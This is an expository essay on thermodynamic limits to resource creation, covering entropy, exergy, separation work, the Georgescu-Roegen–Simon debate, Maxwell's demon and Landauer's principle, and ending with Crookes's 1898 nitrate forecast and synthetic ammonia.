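# Can human ingenuity create low-entropy resources? Thermodynamic limits on technological progress

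## What it would mean to create a low-entropy resource

Every economy runs on matter and energy that can still drive change in their surroundings, such as fuel that will burn, ore far richer than ordinary rock, and sunlight. Writers on the limits of growth call these low-entropy resources, after entropy, a physical quantity that never falls in an isolated system. For half a century economists have disputed whether technology can only find and use such resources or can also create them. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, the Romanian-born economist whose *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) set the terms of the dispute, thought it could only use them. Julian Simon, an American economist, thought people create resources faster than they use them up.

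Copper ore mined in 2023 contained 0.56% copper on average, according to the mining consultancy AME. Plants crush the ore, separate the copper minerals by flotation, smelt them, and use an electric current to plate out almost pure copper. This turns rock of little use into metal for electrical wire. Whether it also creates a low-entropy resource depends on what one counts besides the copper and on what one means by "create".

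### Energy, entropy and the second law

Counting energy can't show whether someone has created a low-entropy resource, because by the first law of thermodynamics nobody can create or destroy energy. After a mine truck burns a litre of diesel, all the fuel's energy still exists in warm exhaust, warm brakes and lifted rock, but nobody can run the truck again on the warm air. Gabriel Lozada (2004), in *Entropy and the Economic Process*, gives the example of an ice cube on a hot pavement. The first law would allow heat to pass from the ice to the air, as long as the air gained what the ice lost. This never happens, and physicists use entropy to explain why.

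When a body at temperature T (in kelvin, counted from absolute zero) takes in heat Q without friction or other waste, its entropy rises by Q/T. When it gives up the same heat at that temperature, its entropy falls by Q/T. If 1,000 joules flow from a body at 400 K to one at 300 K, the hot body loses 2.5 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold one gains 3.3, so the total rises. If the heat flowed the other way, the total would fall, which the second law of thermodynamics rules out for any isolated system. Laboratories measure entropy changes by adding heat in small steps and dividing the heat added in each step by the temperature. *The laws of thermodynamics* (Lozada, 2023) gives the entropy change for one mole of copper (63.5 grams) between absolute zero and room temperature as 33.3 joules per kelvin.

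The law applies to total entropy, so entropy can fall in one place if it rises by at least as much elsewhere. For example, to turn a kilogram of water at 273 K into ice, a freezer must remove about 334 kilojoules of heat, which lowers the water's entropy by about 1.22 kilojoules per kelvin. The kitchen's entropy must rise by at least that much. At 290 K, the kitchen must therefore receive at least about 355 kilojoules of heat, 21 more than the water gave up, and the freezer's motor has to supply the difference as work. These 21 kilojoules are the minimum work that the laws of physics allow for the task. Better engineering can bring a freezer closer to that minimum but not below it.

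### Exergy and the Carnot factor

The same accounting shows how much work a source of heat can provide. Suppose an engine draws 1 megajoule from a furnace that stays at 800 K, in surroundings at 290 K. The heat carries 1,250 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the engine must pass at least that much on to the surroundings, which requires at least 0.36 megajoules of waste heat. At most 0.64 megajoules can leave as work. In general, the share of heat that can become work is 1 − T0/T, where T is the temperature of the source and T0 that of the surroundings. Engineers call this the Carnot factor. For 1 megajoule of heat at 320 K (about 47 °C), the most work the engine can produce is 0.09 megajoules.

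Those two megajoules differ in exergy, the most work that one can draw from something as it comes into balance with its surroundings. The engineer Zoran Rant coined the word, and *Exergy of an open continuous medium* (2022) rightly notes that exergy is what people usually mean when they speak of energy as a resource. Unlike energy, it gets used up. Lohmayer (2020), in *Exergetic Port-Hamiltonian Systems*, takes a 100-watt source of heat at 375 K in surroundings at 300 K, where the Carnot factor is 0.2. If the source is an electric heater, it turns 100 watts of electricity, all of which could have done work, into 100 watts of heat, of which only 20 could, so it destroys 80 watts of exergy without losing any energy.

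Matter at the same temperature as its surroundings also has exergy if it differs from them in composition or concentration. Calculating this exergy requires a baseline. Valero, Valero and Arauzo, in *Evolution of the decrease in mineral exergy throughout the 20th century*, use an imaginary dead planet on which every substance has reacted, dispersed and mixed as far as it will go. A mineral's exergy is then the minimum work needed to form the compound from that planet's common materials and then concentrate it.

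The concentrating step has a simple formula. For a substance whose mole fraction (its share of all the molecules) in an ideal mixture is x, the minimum work of separating out one mole is

W = −RT0 [ln x + ((1 − x)/x) ln(1 − x)]

where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. It follows from the entropy of mixing. A mixture that holds one mole of the substance also holds (1 − x)/x moles of everything else. Mixing the two raised the entropy by −R times the bracket, and whoever wants to undo the mixing must push that much entropy into surroundings at T0. At 290 K the formula gives:

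| Mole fraction x | Minimum work (kJ per mole) | Mixture to handle (moles) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 13.5 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 19.1 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 35.7 | 1,000,000 |

The minimum work grows only with the logarithm of the dilution. Each tenfold dilution adds about 5.6 kilojoules per mole, so a substance at one part in a million needs less than three times the work of one at one part in a hundred. Even at one part in a million, the minimum for a mole is less than the heat of burning a gram of diesel. The practical difficulty is that someone has to dig, pump or grind the whole mixture, and its quantity (last column) grows in direct proportion to the dilution. Valero and colleagues estimate that the exergy actually needed to obtain minerals is tens or even hundreds of times the minimum.

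An ideal mixture is also one whose components do not interact, but the copper in ore is mostly bound to other elements, often as chalcopyrite, a sulphide of copper and iron. By Valero and colleagues' figures, chalcopyrite has a chemical exergy of about 1,534 kilojoules for each mole of copper in it, while the pure metal has only 134, because the sulphide releases energy when it reacts with air. For each atom of copper, then, the refined metal contains less exergy than the ore it came from, even without counting the fuel and electricity used, which reverses the opening puzzle. Refining increases the copper's concentration and its usefulness for electrical work, but exergy does not measure usefulness.

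Minimum work also does not translate directly into a fuel bill. Lozada objects to talk of minimum energy requirements because sulphuric acid will dissolve the copper out of an oxide ore without fuel or power. This is a valid warning against equating exergy with purchased energy. But the acid supplies exergy, because it is far from equilibrium with its surroundings, and the reaction leaves the copper as ions in solution. To recover the metal, a plant still needs electricity or a more reactive metal, such as scrap iron, to replace the copper in solution.

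### Entropy is not untidiness

Entropy is not the same as disorder, though popular accounts explain it that way, so a refinery does not necessarily lower entropy by sorting copper from rock. In a copper smelter, the melt separates by itself into a heavy layer of copper-bearing sulphide (matte) and a lighter layer of waste (slag) above it. Lozada (2017), in *The Hotelling Rule for Entropy-constrained Economic Growth*, points out that as the layers separate, entropy rises even though disorder falls and the material becomes more useful. The same thing happens when oil and water separate in a jar.

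Floyd (2007), in *Thermodynamics, entropy and disorder in futures studies*, traces the mistake of equating entropy with disorder to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used "disorder" as an image for a more exact idea. Boltzmann counted the ways in which particles can share their energy. If three particles share 6 units of energy and each can hold 1, 2 or 3 units, there is one way for all three to hold 2 units and there are six ways for them to hold 1, 2 and 3. Entropy is proportional to the logarithm of the number of ways. With trillions of particles, a system left alone ends up, for all practical purposes, in the condition that can occur in the most ways. The count covers energy as well as position, which is why a melt can separate into layers and still gain entropy.

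Writers on both sides of the debate have confused entropy with disorder. Lozada finds this confusion in Georgescu-Roegen's work, and Simon cited the gold piled up in Fort Knox as evidence against rising entropy.

"Low-entropy resource" is therefore shorthand, and can mislead if taken literally. Water in a kettle gains entropy as it heats, but it becomes more useful because its temperature moves further from that of the kitchen, which raises its exergy. In the physical sense, something is a resource because it has not yet reached equilibrium with its surroundings.

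### Where the boundary runs

An isolated system exchanges neither energy nor matter with its surroundings, a closed system exchanges only energy, and an open system exchanges both. The Earth is very nearly closed, since the meteorites and dust that arrive and the gas that escapes hardly change the stock of any metal. It radiates about as much energy as it receives from the Sun. But sunlight comes from a surface at almost 5,800 K, while the Earth emits infrared radiation at about 255 K, so the Earth gives off far more entropy than it takes in. This allows forests to grow and entropy to fall in particular places for billions of years.

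Much of the disagreement over whether the second law applies to the economy comes from loose use of these words. Simon (1996), in *The Grand Theory*, a chapter of *The Ultimate Resource 2*, states the law for a "closed" system, where a physicist would say "isolated", and replies that the Earth is not one. He is right about that, because the Earth receives sunlight. But the law still applies to everything on Earth, and any calculation of the total entropy change has to include the Sun. In Lozada's example, a farmer's soil can return each year to its state of the year before, as long as the Sun's entropy rises enough to compensate.

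It also matters whether a source of exergy is a store or a flow. Coal is a store, a fixed amount that use depletes, so a generation that burns a tonne leaves a tonne less for the next. Sunlight is a flow, which arrives at a given rate whether or not anyone uses it. Letting it fall on bare rock saves nothing for later, since the light turns to lukewarm heat anyway. But nobody can use next year's sunlight today, so a flow limits the rate of use, while a store limits the total.

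### Three meanings of "create"

Creating a low-entropy resource could mean increasing the total exergy of an isolated system, which the second law forbids. Energy return on investment (EROI), the energy a source delivers divided by the energy used to obtain it, can exceed 1 without such a gain because it excludes the energy already in the source. An oilfield with an EROI of 20 delivers twenty units of energy for every unit used in drilling and pumping, which leaves 95% of its output for the rest of the economy. An EROI of 2 leaves half, and an EROI of 1 leaves nothing. If the energy originally in the oil is also counted as an input, the field's output does not exceed its input.

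"Create" can also mean increasing exergy in one place by using up more of it in another. Freezers routinely do this when they make ice, as do chargers when they fill batteries. Making fuel out of air and water is also physically possible, but it requires a minimum amount of exergy, which the maker has to draw from a store or a flow.

When economists talk about creating a resource, they mostly mean making useless matter useful. Erich Zimmermann's 1933 definition, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, called resources "the environment in the service of man". Under this definition, a thing becomes a resource when people want what it can do and know how to use it. Uranium had as much energy in its nuclei in 1900 as in 1950, but nobody could have run a power station on it before physicists discovered fission in 1938. The discovery made uranium an energy resource without lowering the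 entropy of anything.

Mining statistics record this kind of creation every year. The United States Geological Survey (USGS, 2026) defines a reserve as the part of a known deposit that could be extracted profitably at the time of the estimate. The world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since produced some 712 million tonnes, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million. The Earth did not gain any copper in those years. Companies explored more ground, methods and prices changed, and copper that had not counted as reserves came to be counted. Flanagan (2026), in *Copper*, cites an assessment that, as of 2015, identified deposits held 1.5 billion tonnes of copper and undiscovered deposits an estimated 3.5 billion more. Reserves can therefore grow without any increase in the metal in the ground, and small reserves do not prove that the metal is nearly exhausted.

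Resource pessimists, led by Georgescu-Roegen, hold that ingenuity can find stores of low entropy and, within physical limits on efficiency, waste less of them, but can never add to them. They argue that because industrial life draws mainly on finite stores in the Earth, depletion must eventually outrun innovation.

Resource optimists such as Simon and the economists Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz hold that new knowledge keeps turning useless matter into resources. They also hold that physical scarcity need not limit output because of substitution, which means replacing a scarce input with another material, with capital or with a different way of providing the same service. In a passage reprinted by the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2018), Simon saw no more limit to resources than to "the number of thoughts a person might have".

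## Georgescu-Roegen's argument and the physical objections to it

Georgescu-Roegen was a mainstream economist before he turned to thermodynamics. Mayumi (2009) recounts that Joseph Schumpeter, then at Harvard, wanted to write a treatise with him, but Georgescu-Roegen declined and returned to Bucharest in 1936. He emigrated to the United States in 1948 and taught at Vanderbilt University from 1950 to 1976. By the 1960s he had contributed to the standard theories of consumption and production but had grown dissatisfied with them. Couix (2019), in *Natural resources in the theory of production*, calls his method "interdisciplinary consistency", meaning that economists should accept what physicists have established about energy and matter and make their theories fit.

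Georgescu-Roegen laid the foundations of his argument in his 1971 book. In *Energy And Economic Myths*, Georgescu-Roegen (1975) used them to criticize economists who saw no limit to technology.

### A finite dowry that people can use only once

Georgescu-Roegen described economic life as "a continuous transformation of low entropy into high entropy". He gave the example of a railway engine. After a journey, all the energy from the coal it burned still exists, but it has changed from what he called available energy, which can do work, to latent energy, which can't. People can therefore use a given amount of low entropy only once, whereas a field can bear a crop every year. His student Herman Daly later said that nobody can burn the same lump of coal twice. Recycling the energy doesn't help because, as Lozada notes, it takes more energy than it recovers.

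Georgescu-Roegen called available energy accessible only if extracting, transporting and refining it takes less energy than it delivers, which means an EROI above 1. If miners must burn 1.2 tonnes of coal to raise one tonne from a thin, deep seam, the seam contains available energy but no accessible energy. For this reason he was unimpressed by estimates that the top mile of the Earth's crust holds a million times as much metal as the known reserves. He granted that nobody could say how much coal was accessible and that estimates of natural resources had always turned out too low, but an unknown quantity can still be finite.

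Might technology stretch a finite quantity forever? Georgescu-Roegen answered with a piece of elementary mathematics: a sequence can rise without end and never pass a ceiling. An engine whose efficiency went from 50% of the theoretical maximum to 75%, then 87.5%, and so on, would improve forever and never double its original performance. Some of his opponents believed that technology improves exponentially. He wrote their belief as

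i = i0(1 + r)^(−t)

where i is the input needed for each unit of output, i0 is its value at the start, r is the yearly rate of improvement and t is the number of years. In this formula the input shrinks towards zero, so that production "would ultimately become incorporeal". The minimum work for freezing a kilogram of water in a kitchen at 290 K, 21 kilojoules, shows what is wrong with it. If a freezer uses 210 kilojoules for the job today and improves by 2% a year, it reaches the minimum after about 116 years. In year 117 the formula requires something physically impossible.

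Optimists also appealed to substitution. The economists Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse had written in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963) that "nature imposes particular scarcities, not an inescapable general scarcity". Georgescu-Roegen agreed that only a few elements are as irreplaceable as phosphorus is in living things, and that aluminium had replaced iron and copper in many uses. But aluminium also comes out of the ground, and smelting it takes a great deal of electricity. This kind of substitution shifts demand to another part of the same finite stock, which keeps shrinking.

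He put the limit into symbols. Let S be the amount of accessible resources in the Earth's crust, P the population in a given year and s the amount that each person depletes in that year. Then, adding up all years,

P1s1 + P2s2 + P3s3 + … ≤ S

If s never falls below some minimum, the total years of human life can never exceed S divided by that minimum. A constant population also uses up S eventually, only later than a growing one. Daly and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) proposed a stationary economy as a way to safety, so Georgescu-Roegen criticised them as well as the optimists.

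The inequality is sound, but the conclusion assumes that each person's use cannot fall below some minimum. If use per person could keep shrinking like the terms of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, whose sum never exceeds 1, a finite S would last forever. Solow and Stiglitz built growth models in which something like this happens. Georgescu-Roegen thought it impossible unless humanity returned to gathering berries for food.

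Georgescu-Roegen also had to explain Barnett and Morse's finding that between 1870 and 1957 American farms and mines needed less and less labour and capital for each unit of output, as one would expect if technology were overcoming scarcity. He accepted the trend but attributed it to cheap mineral energy. During those decades prospectors had found oil, gas and coal much faster than anyone burned them, and many of the new deposits were easy to work. Energy from minerals became cheap, so firms used it in place of labour and needed less labour per unit of output. Because the trend depended on this "exceptional bonanza", he argued, it does not show that technique alone can keep costs falling. His explanation can be tested, because it implies that costs should rise once miners have used up the rich deposits and must turn to poor ones.

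### Three kinds of innovation

Georgescu-Roegen took technology seriously and sorted innovations into three kinds by their effect on the stock of low entropy. Economy innovations save some of it. Examples are a furnace that burns its fuel more completely, a bearing with less friction, a lamp that gives more light for the same electricity, and a material that takes less energy to produce. Substitution innovations, a narrower category than economists usually mean by "substitution", replace human effort with physical or chemical energy, as gunpowder did when it displaced the catapult. They often make new things possible, such as flight. Spectrum innovations create new consumer goods, and his examples were the hat and nylon stockings. Most inventions belong to more than one kind.

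People tend to count all three kinds of innovation as progress against scarcity, but only economy innovations make a given stock go further. A mechanical digger, for example, saves labour but uses up diesel. Georgescu-Roegen pointed out that world steel consumption per person rose by 44% between 1957 and 1967, a decade of rapid technical progress. He thought the faster depletion that came with progress outweighed any saving per unit of output.

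However, he also classed "the discovery of how to use new kinds of accessible low entropy" as an economy innovation. This is odd, because a more efficient boiler saves coal that people already knew how to burn, while the discovery of fission let them use a store that had been worthless as a source of energy. He thought such discoveries had generally set off the great strides in technology, and that no great stride could happen unless a great expansion of known mineral deposits followed. So he conceded more to the optimists than his polemical tone suggests. Both sides agreed that knowledge can enlarge the accessible stock, but disagreed about whether it can do so without end.

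### Could knowledge beat the second law?

If knowledge alone could lower entropy, the stock of low-entropy resources would not be finite in any sense that mattered. The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell raised this possibility in a letter of 1867. He imagined a box of gas at an even temperature, divided by a wall with a tiny door, and a being small and quick enough to see single molecules. The being opens the door to let fast molecules pass to the right and slow ones to the left. Eventually the right side is hot and the left side cold, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. The being, which physicists came to call Maxwell's demon, has done no work on the gas and has used only its knowledge of the molecules.

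In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle and looks to see which half contains the molecule. It then attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule, by bouncing against it, lifts the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty side. One molecule in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. As its space grows from half the box to the whole box, the work adds up to

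W = kT ln 2

and the molecule makes up the energy by taking heat from its surroundings. The box is now as it was at the start and the cycle can begin again. For each yes-or-no fact about the molecule, one bit of information, the engine seems to have turned heat at a single temperature wholly into work, which the second law rules out.

At 300 K, Maxwell's demon can use one bit of information to extract about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. To extract a kilowatt-hour, it would need about 1.25 × 10²⁷ bits, enough to fill about 157 trillion one-terabyte drives.

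The puzzle remains even though the number is small, because nothing yet offsets the gain. The solution came from the study of computers. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing a bit turns at least kT ln 2 of work into heat. Before the erasure, a memory cell may be in either of two states, and afterwards it is in one. This lowers the cell's entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much, which at temperature T requires at least kT ln 2 of heat.

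Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett applied this to the demon in 1982. Earlier physicists, following Léon Brillouin, had looked for the hidden dissipation in observing the molecule. Bennett showed that a demon could in principle observe it with arbitrarily little dissipation. But the demon has to record the result, and it must clear that record before it can return to its starting state. Clearing the record takes at least as much work as the engine gained. A demon with a large blank memory could postpone the clearing by filling one cell after another, but it would then be using the blank memory, a finite low-entropy resource, as fuel.

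Yonggun Jun, Momčilo Gavrilov and John Bechhoefer measured the work needed to erase one bit in *High-Precision Test of Landauer's Principle in a Feedback Trap* (2014). They tracked a microscopic particle in water with a camera, while a computer used electric fields to push it as if it sat in a landscape with two valleys separated by a ridge. One valley stood for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the ridge, tilted the landscape to one side and raised the ridge again, so that the particle ended in the same valley wherever it had begun. Because faster cycles take more work, they ran the cycle at various speeds and extrapolated to an infinitely slow one. The average work came to 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, compared with a predicted minimum of 0.69 kT. In a control experiment they moved the landscape in a similar way but left the particle free to end in either valley, and the work approached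 zero. Single erasures sometimes took less work than the minimum, as statistical physics predicts, but the average did not.

The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in the late 1990s that this defence is circular. Landauer's bound follows from the second law, so it cannot be used to prove that law against a demon. The objection is fair as a point of logic. Bennett's analysis assumes that the law holds and identifies which step produces the compensating entropy. The evidence for the law itself is still the failure of countless attempts to break it.

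Georgescu-Roegen would have liked the result but not the statistical account of entropy on which Landauer and Bennett based it. He rejected that account because he thought it encouraged people to hope that a clever device could make improbable events happen at will. The physicist Percy Bridgman had called this hope "bootlegging entropy", and Georgescu-Roegen found it in popular writing on energy, including the claims for breeder reactors.

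One of Georgescu-Roegen's own examples shows how easily the entropy argument goes wrong. Some writers hoped for a catalyst that would split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen, which people could then burn as fuel. He replied that water has a higher entropy than the two gases, but it has a lower one. At room temperature, splitting a mole of liquid water raises the entropy of the material by about 163 joules per kelvin. He was right that the scheme fails, but showing why requires exergy, not entropy alone. Splitting the mole takes at least 237 kilojoules of work, and recombining the gases can return at most the same amount.

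Simon's "thoughts", however, differ from a demon's bits. A bit recording where one molecule is can yield kT ln 2 of work once, and is then out of date. Any number of engineers can use the knowledge that neutrons split uranium-235 without using it up, but each use consumes exergy that the nuclei already contained. Such knowledge can give access to an unlimited number of exergy stores only if an unlimited number exist.

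### Sunlight and the dwindling stock

Many people have supported Simon's reply that the Earth is not an isolated system. The philosopher Mark Sagoff gave a version of it in *Carrying Capacity and Ecological Economics* (1995). Ecological economists, whose school Daly helped to found, reasoned from the premise that the economy depends on a dwindling stock of low entropy. Sagoff rejected this premise because the Sun supplies the Earth with far more energy than people use.

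Georgescu-Roegen had made himself vulnerable to this objection. In 1971 he wrote that the low entropy in our environment "decreases continuously and irrevocably". If "environment" means the Earth's surface, the claim is wrong, because forests use sunlight to regrow their wood after each felling.

But Georgescu-Roegen knew about the Sun, and his 1975 article gives figures for its energy. He measured energy in Q, a unit of 10¹⁸ British thermal units, or about 1.06 × 10²¹ joules. He estimated that 5,300 Q of sunlight reached the top of the atmosphere each year, while the world used 0.2 Q. All the recoverable fossil fuel held about 200 Q, equal to two weeks of sunlight. He noted that no generation can reduce the sunlight that later ones receive, and that using it adds no extra heat to the Earth. He recommended it as "the only clean and essentially unlimited source", although he doubted whether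 the devices of his day could achieve this potential.

The energy analyst Michael Liebreich accused the economist Tim Jackson of ignoring the Sun. Jackson replied in *How the light gets in*, recalling that almost thirty years earlier he had used Georgescu-Roegen's 1971 book to persuade the journal *Energy Policy* to take a series of articles on renewable energy, when people in Britain still saw solar power as a hobby for eccentrics.

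Lozada (2016) accepts the demand for an isolated system, draws the boundary around the whole solar system, and treats the entropy increase remaining before the final "heat death" as an exhaustible stock that an ideal planner would ration. The idea is consistent, but the stock is hardly scarce on a human scale. By Georgescu-Roegen's figures, the Sun radiates 10¹³ Q a year, of which the Earth intercepts about one part in two billion.

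He still warned of a dwindling dowry, mainly because of materials. There is no practical way to turn energy into matter, so sunlight can replace coal but not the silver or iron that earlier generations have scattered. He considered concentrated materials the most critical part of the dowry, and wrote that every Cadillac meant "fewer plowshares for some future generations".

The *Journal of Environmental Economics and Management* published a dispute over whether the entropy law applies to materials at all. Jeffrey Young (1991) argued in *Is the Entropy Law Relevant to the Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity?* that the law adds nothing to existing models of long-run growth. The fullest account of his reasoning is a critique by McMahon and Mrozek (1997), *Economics, entropy and sustainability*. Young held that the law applies to energy but not to matter, and that the Earth receives almost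 unlimited energy from the Sun. He then proposed a thought experiment in which limitless energy and knowledge make it possible to keep recovering useful materials from the vast quantities of useless ones. He also called entropy "an anthropomorphic concept intimately associated with what is useful", which made it depend on current technology.

Kenneth Townsend (1992), in a comment under the same title, agreed that Young had summarised his opponents faithfully but found Young's physics unsupportable, especially the claim about matter. Herman Daly (1992), in a reply subtitled *Yes, of Course It Is!*, objected that even if entropy is an anthropomorphic concept, it need not be defined by current technology. Young answered both in *Entropy and Natural Resource Scarcity* (1994).

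Townsend was right about matter. The formula for the minimum work of separation comes from the entropy of mixing, and it applies to copper ions in seawater as much as to gases in a box. But this weakens Young's argument less than it seems to, because people can undo the mixing with exergy from outside, and the minimum work is small. According to McMahon and Mrozek, Young's critics also accused him of breaking the second law, because his Earth goes on doing work at a constant rate forever. An isolated system could not do that, but a closed system that receives sunlight can for as long as the Sun lasts, as wind and rivers have shown for billions of years. The weak point in Young's argument was the word "limitless", because sunlight arrives at a fixed rate and so limits how much rock or seawater people can process in a year, however much they know.

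McMahon and Mrozek thought that Daly and Townsend had relied too much on examples of diminishing returns, so they replied instead by comparing resources to a heap of sand from which people take one grain at a time. No single removal turns the heap into something less than a heap, yet the heap eventually disappears. In the same way, a resource can seem abundant until shortly before it runs out. The analogy gives a reason to distrust prices as a warning of scarcity, but it has no bearing on whether resources are finite or whether sunlight replenishes them.

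The remark about anthropomorphism needs a fuller answer than Daly's, because physicists have said much the same. Edwin Jaynes, in *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), imagined two kinds of argon that no chemist can tell apart. When they mix, chemists record no change of entropy. If someone then discovers a substance that dissolves only one kind, an engineer can use it to get work from the mixing, at most about 3.3 kilojoules for a mole of each at 290 K. The entropy that scientists assign to a thing therefore depends on which differences they can detect and control. Similarly, a chemist who calculated the exergy of uranium in 1900 would have left out its nuclear energy, which accounts for nearly all of it.

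This is the optimists' best physical argument, and it explains why a list of the world's low-entropy resources is never final. But in Jaynes's example the two gases differed before anyone noticed. Once they have mixed, it is too late for the discovery to yield work, and separating them takes at least as much work as their mixing could have yielded. Knowledge can reveal an existing difference, which people can then use once.

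### Carnot's limit and the oil well

In the 1975 article, Georgescu-Roegen wrote that the ratio of energy obtained to energy spent, for example in an oilfield, has a theoretical limit in every situation, "as we know from Carnot". Couix objects that Carnot did not prove this. A heat engine transforms part of the heat it receives into work, so the second law limits the ratio of work to heat. Oil, by contrast, is already in the ground, and the crew spends energy to reach it rather than transforming that energy into oil.

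The physical limit on an oil well's EROI is very high. Raising a tonne of crude 2,000 metres takes at least 20 megajoules, and burning it releases about 42,000. If lifting were the only use of energy, the EROI would be roughly 2,000, and where underground pressure pushes the oil to the surface, even that energy isn't needed. Real fields also use energy for steel, drilling, friction and refining. As the easy deposits run out, these energy requirements may rise and the EROI may fall, but because of geology rather than the physical limit.

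An EROI of 1 is not an absolute threshold for "accessible" energy, because EROI compares quantities of energy and ignores their quality. Someone with plenty of low-grade heat or sunlight may sensibly use 1.2 units of it to obtain one unit of aviation fuel. But a whole society can't get its energy this way, since the 1.2 units have to come from a source that yields a surplus.

Lozada points out that Carnot's limit applies only to heat engines, not to fuel cells, which turn a fuel's chemical energy directly into electricity. At room temperature, a hydrogen fuel cell can in principle convert up to 237 of the 286 kilojoules that a mole of hydrogen releases when it burns, or 83%.

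The reply is to replace Carnot's limit with a more general one, which Lozada identifies as Lord Kelvin's principle of the degradation of energy. This principle applies to every use of energy, including fuel cells, smelters and refrigerators. Whenever a process increases total entropy, it destroys an amount of potential work equal to that increase multiplied by the temperature of the coldest surroundings available. For Lohmayer's 100-watt electric heater, which creates 0.267 joules per kelvin of entropy every second, the principle gives the same 80-watt loss as the Carnot factor. A defender of Georgescu-Roegen's ceiling can therefore argue, without relying on Carnot, that each physical task requires a minimum amount of work. This ceiling limits what people can do with a given amount of energy, but not how much energy they will find.

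### Poisonous mushrooms and the value of low entropy

A few earlier writers, including the German physicist Georg Helm and the Polish sociologist Leon Winiarski, had tried to reduce economic value to low entropy. Georgescu-Roegen rejected this. He wrote that low entropy is necessary for a thing to have value but not sufficient. His example was poisonous mushrooms, which have low entropy but are worth nothing.

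The claim that low entropy is necessary for usefulness needs some qualification. A stone that holds a door open is useful even though it is practically in equilibrium with its surroundings. Refined copper contains less exergy than the chalcopyrite it came from. People need a supply of exergy to make, move and use things, but the things themselves may contain very little.

The larger difficulty is that low entropy is necessary for value but not sufficient. As Couix observes, this condition does not determine how much value a given amount of low entropy can yield, which is the question that divides the two camps. For a physical quantity, one can often calculate the limit. A watt of power can produce at most between about 250 and 370 lumens of white light, depending on how strictly one defines white. The best LED lamps already give around 200, so they can't improve even twofold. But people want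 light for what it lets them do, and a small lamp clipped to a book lets someone read as well as a chandelier does, with perhaps a hundredth of the light. Physicists have no corresponding limit on how much reading a watt can make possible.

For some tasks, the minimum energy needed is zero. Moving a parcel between two towns at the same altitude takes no work in principle, because all the energy a van uses goes into friction, air resistance and braking. Similarly, Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer that never erases anything can avoid the energy loss that Landauer's principle requires for erasing information. No real van or computer will reach zero, and faster ones generally waste more energy, but for these tasks there is no level above zero at which progress must stop.

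Georgescu-Roegen replied that services depend on physical things, so output without matter or energy is a fantasy of the Garden of Eden. This is a convincing argument against an economy that uses no matter or energy, but it does not show that the value people get from each unit of exergy has a ceiling, and he never derived one.

### The argument that survives

With these corrections the argument becomes narrower and much harder to attack. Let X be the exergy in all the stores that people will ever be able to reach, F the exergy that they can collect each year from flows such as sunlight, and U the least that they are willing or able to use each year. If U is greater than F, the stores can last at most

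X / (U − F) years

and no invention can add to what the stores contain. If F is at least as large as U, no end date follows from the exergy supply while the flow lasts.

Georgescu-Roegen's own figures show how much depends on F. In 1975 the world used 0.2 Q a year, fossil fuels held about 200 Q, and waterfalls, the main flow then used for power, supplied about 0.008 Q a year. At a constant rate of use, the fuels would have lasted about 1,040 years, and a discovery that doubled them would have doubled that time. (He expected only "a few more decades" because consumption was growing, but half a century later fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy.) To sustain the 1975 rate indefinitely, people would have had to collect 0.2 Q a year from the Sun, or one part in 26,500 of what arrives at the top of the atmosphere.

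New knowledge can change each of these quantities. Prospectors and physicists can enlarge X by finding stores or learning how to use them, though never beyond what exists. Engineers can raise F up to the rate at which the flow arrives, and they can lower U towards the minimum work required for the tasks people insist on. The second law alone does not determine whether U must stay above F, so settling the dispute between pessimists and optimists requires measuring the quantities involved.

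The formula also leaves out materials. A solar economy needs copper for its wires and silver for its panels, which sunlight does not supply. Georgescu-Roegen came to think that materials were a tighter limit than energy, and he later proposed a "fourth law" of thermodynamics under which matter, like energy, becomes less available for use.

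## Ammonia: replacing a mined deposit with air and fuel

At the end of the nineteenth century, farmers who wanted to add nitrogen to their soil relied heavily on sodium nitrate from a desert in northern Chile. The English chemist William Crookes warned in 1898 that the deposit would soon run out. Fifteen years later a German company was using nitrogen from air to make ammonia, which can also fertilize soil. Its factory ran on coal, so the company was using up one resource to turn something seemingly worthless into another.

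### Crookes's forecast

Nitrogen makes up 78% of air, but most plants cannot use it as a gas. They need "fixed" nitrogen, which is combined with other elements, as in nitrate or ammonia. In his *Address of the President before the British Association*, Crookes argued that bread-eating nations would run out of new wheat land by about 1931 and then have to grow more on each acre. A field at Rothamsted in England had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure, and 36.4 over the next thirteen with sodium nitrate and other minerals. He calculated that farmers would need another 12 million tons of nitrate a year, ten times what Chile exported, to raise the world average from 12.7 bushels an acre to 20.

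Crookes said that farmers who spread nitrate were "drawing on the earth's capital". Cautious local estimates were that the nitrate beds would last twenty to thirty years at the rate of export at the time. Crookes allowed for poorer material and estimated fifty years, but the same beds would last no more than four at the rate that wheat would require.

Crookes proposed to fix nitrogen from the air with electricity. Nitrogen burns in an electric arc, and chemists can turn the products into nitrate. Using a laboratory experiment by Lord Rayleigh, he estimated that each ton of sodium nitrate would take 14,000 kilowatt-hours. With cheap power from Niagara Falls, a ton would cost at most £5, compared with £7 10s for the Chilean product. He also asked whether he was "simply shifting difficulties a little further back", from nitrate to electricity, and replied that Niagara alone could supply enough.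 By his own figures it could not, because making 12 million tons a year would take about 19 gigawatts day and night, while all the water that goes over the falls could deliver about 3.

Farmers turned to synthetic fertiliser, so the nitrate beds did not run out. Deposits like Chile's now contribute very little to the world's supply, according to Brioche (2026), in *Nitrogen (Fixed)—Ammonia*. Wheat yields average about 3.5 tonnes a hectare, some four times the 1898 figure, because of better varieties and more nitrogen. Crookes (1917), in *The Wheat Problem*, reprinted a preface in which he had invited readers to stone him "as a false prophet" if something unforeseen upset his forecast. He had called the forecast a warning and had predicted that chemists would prevent the famine; his main mistake was about how they would do it.

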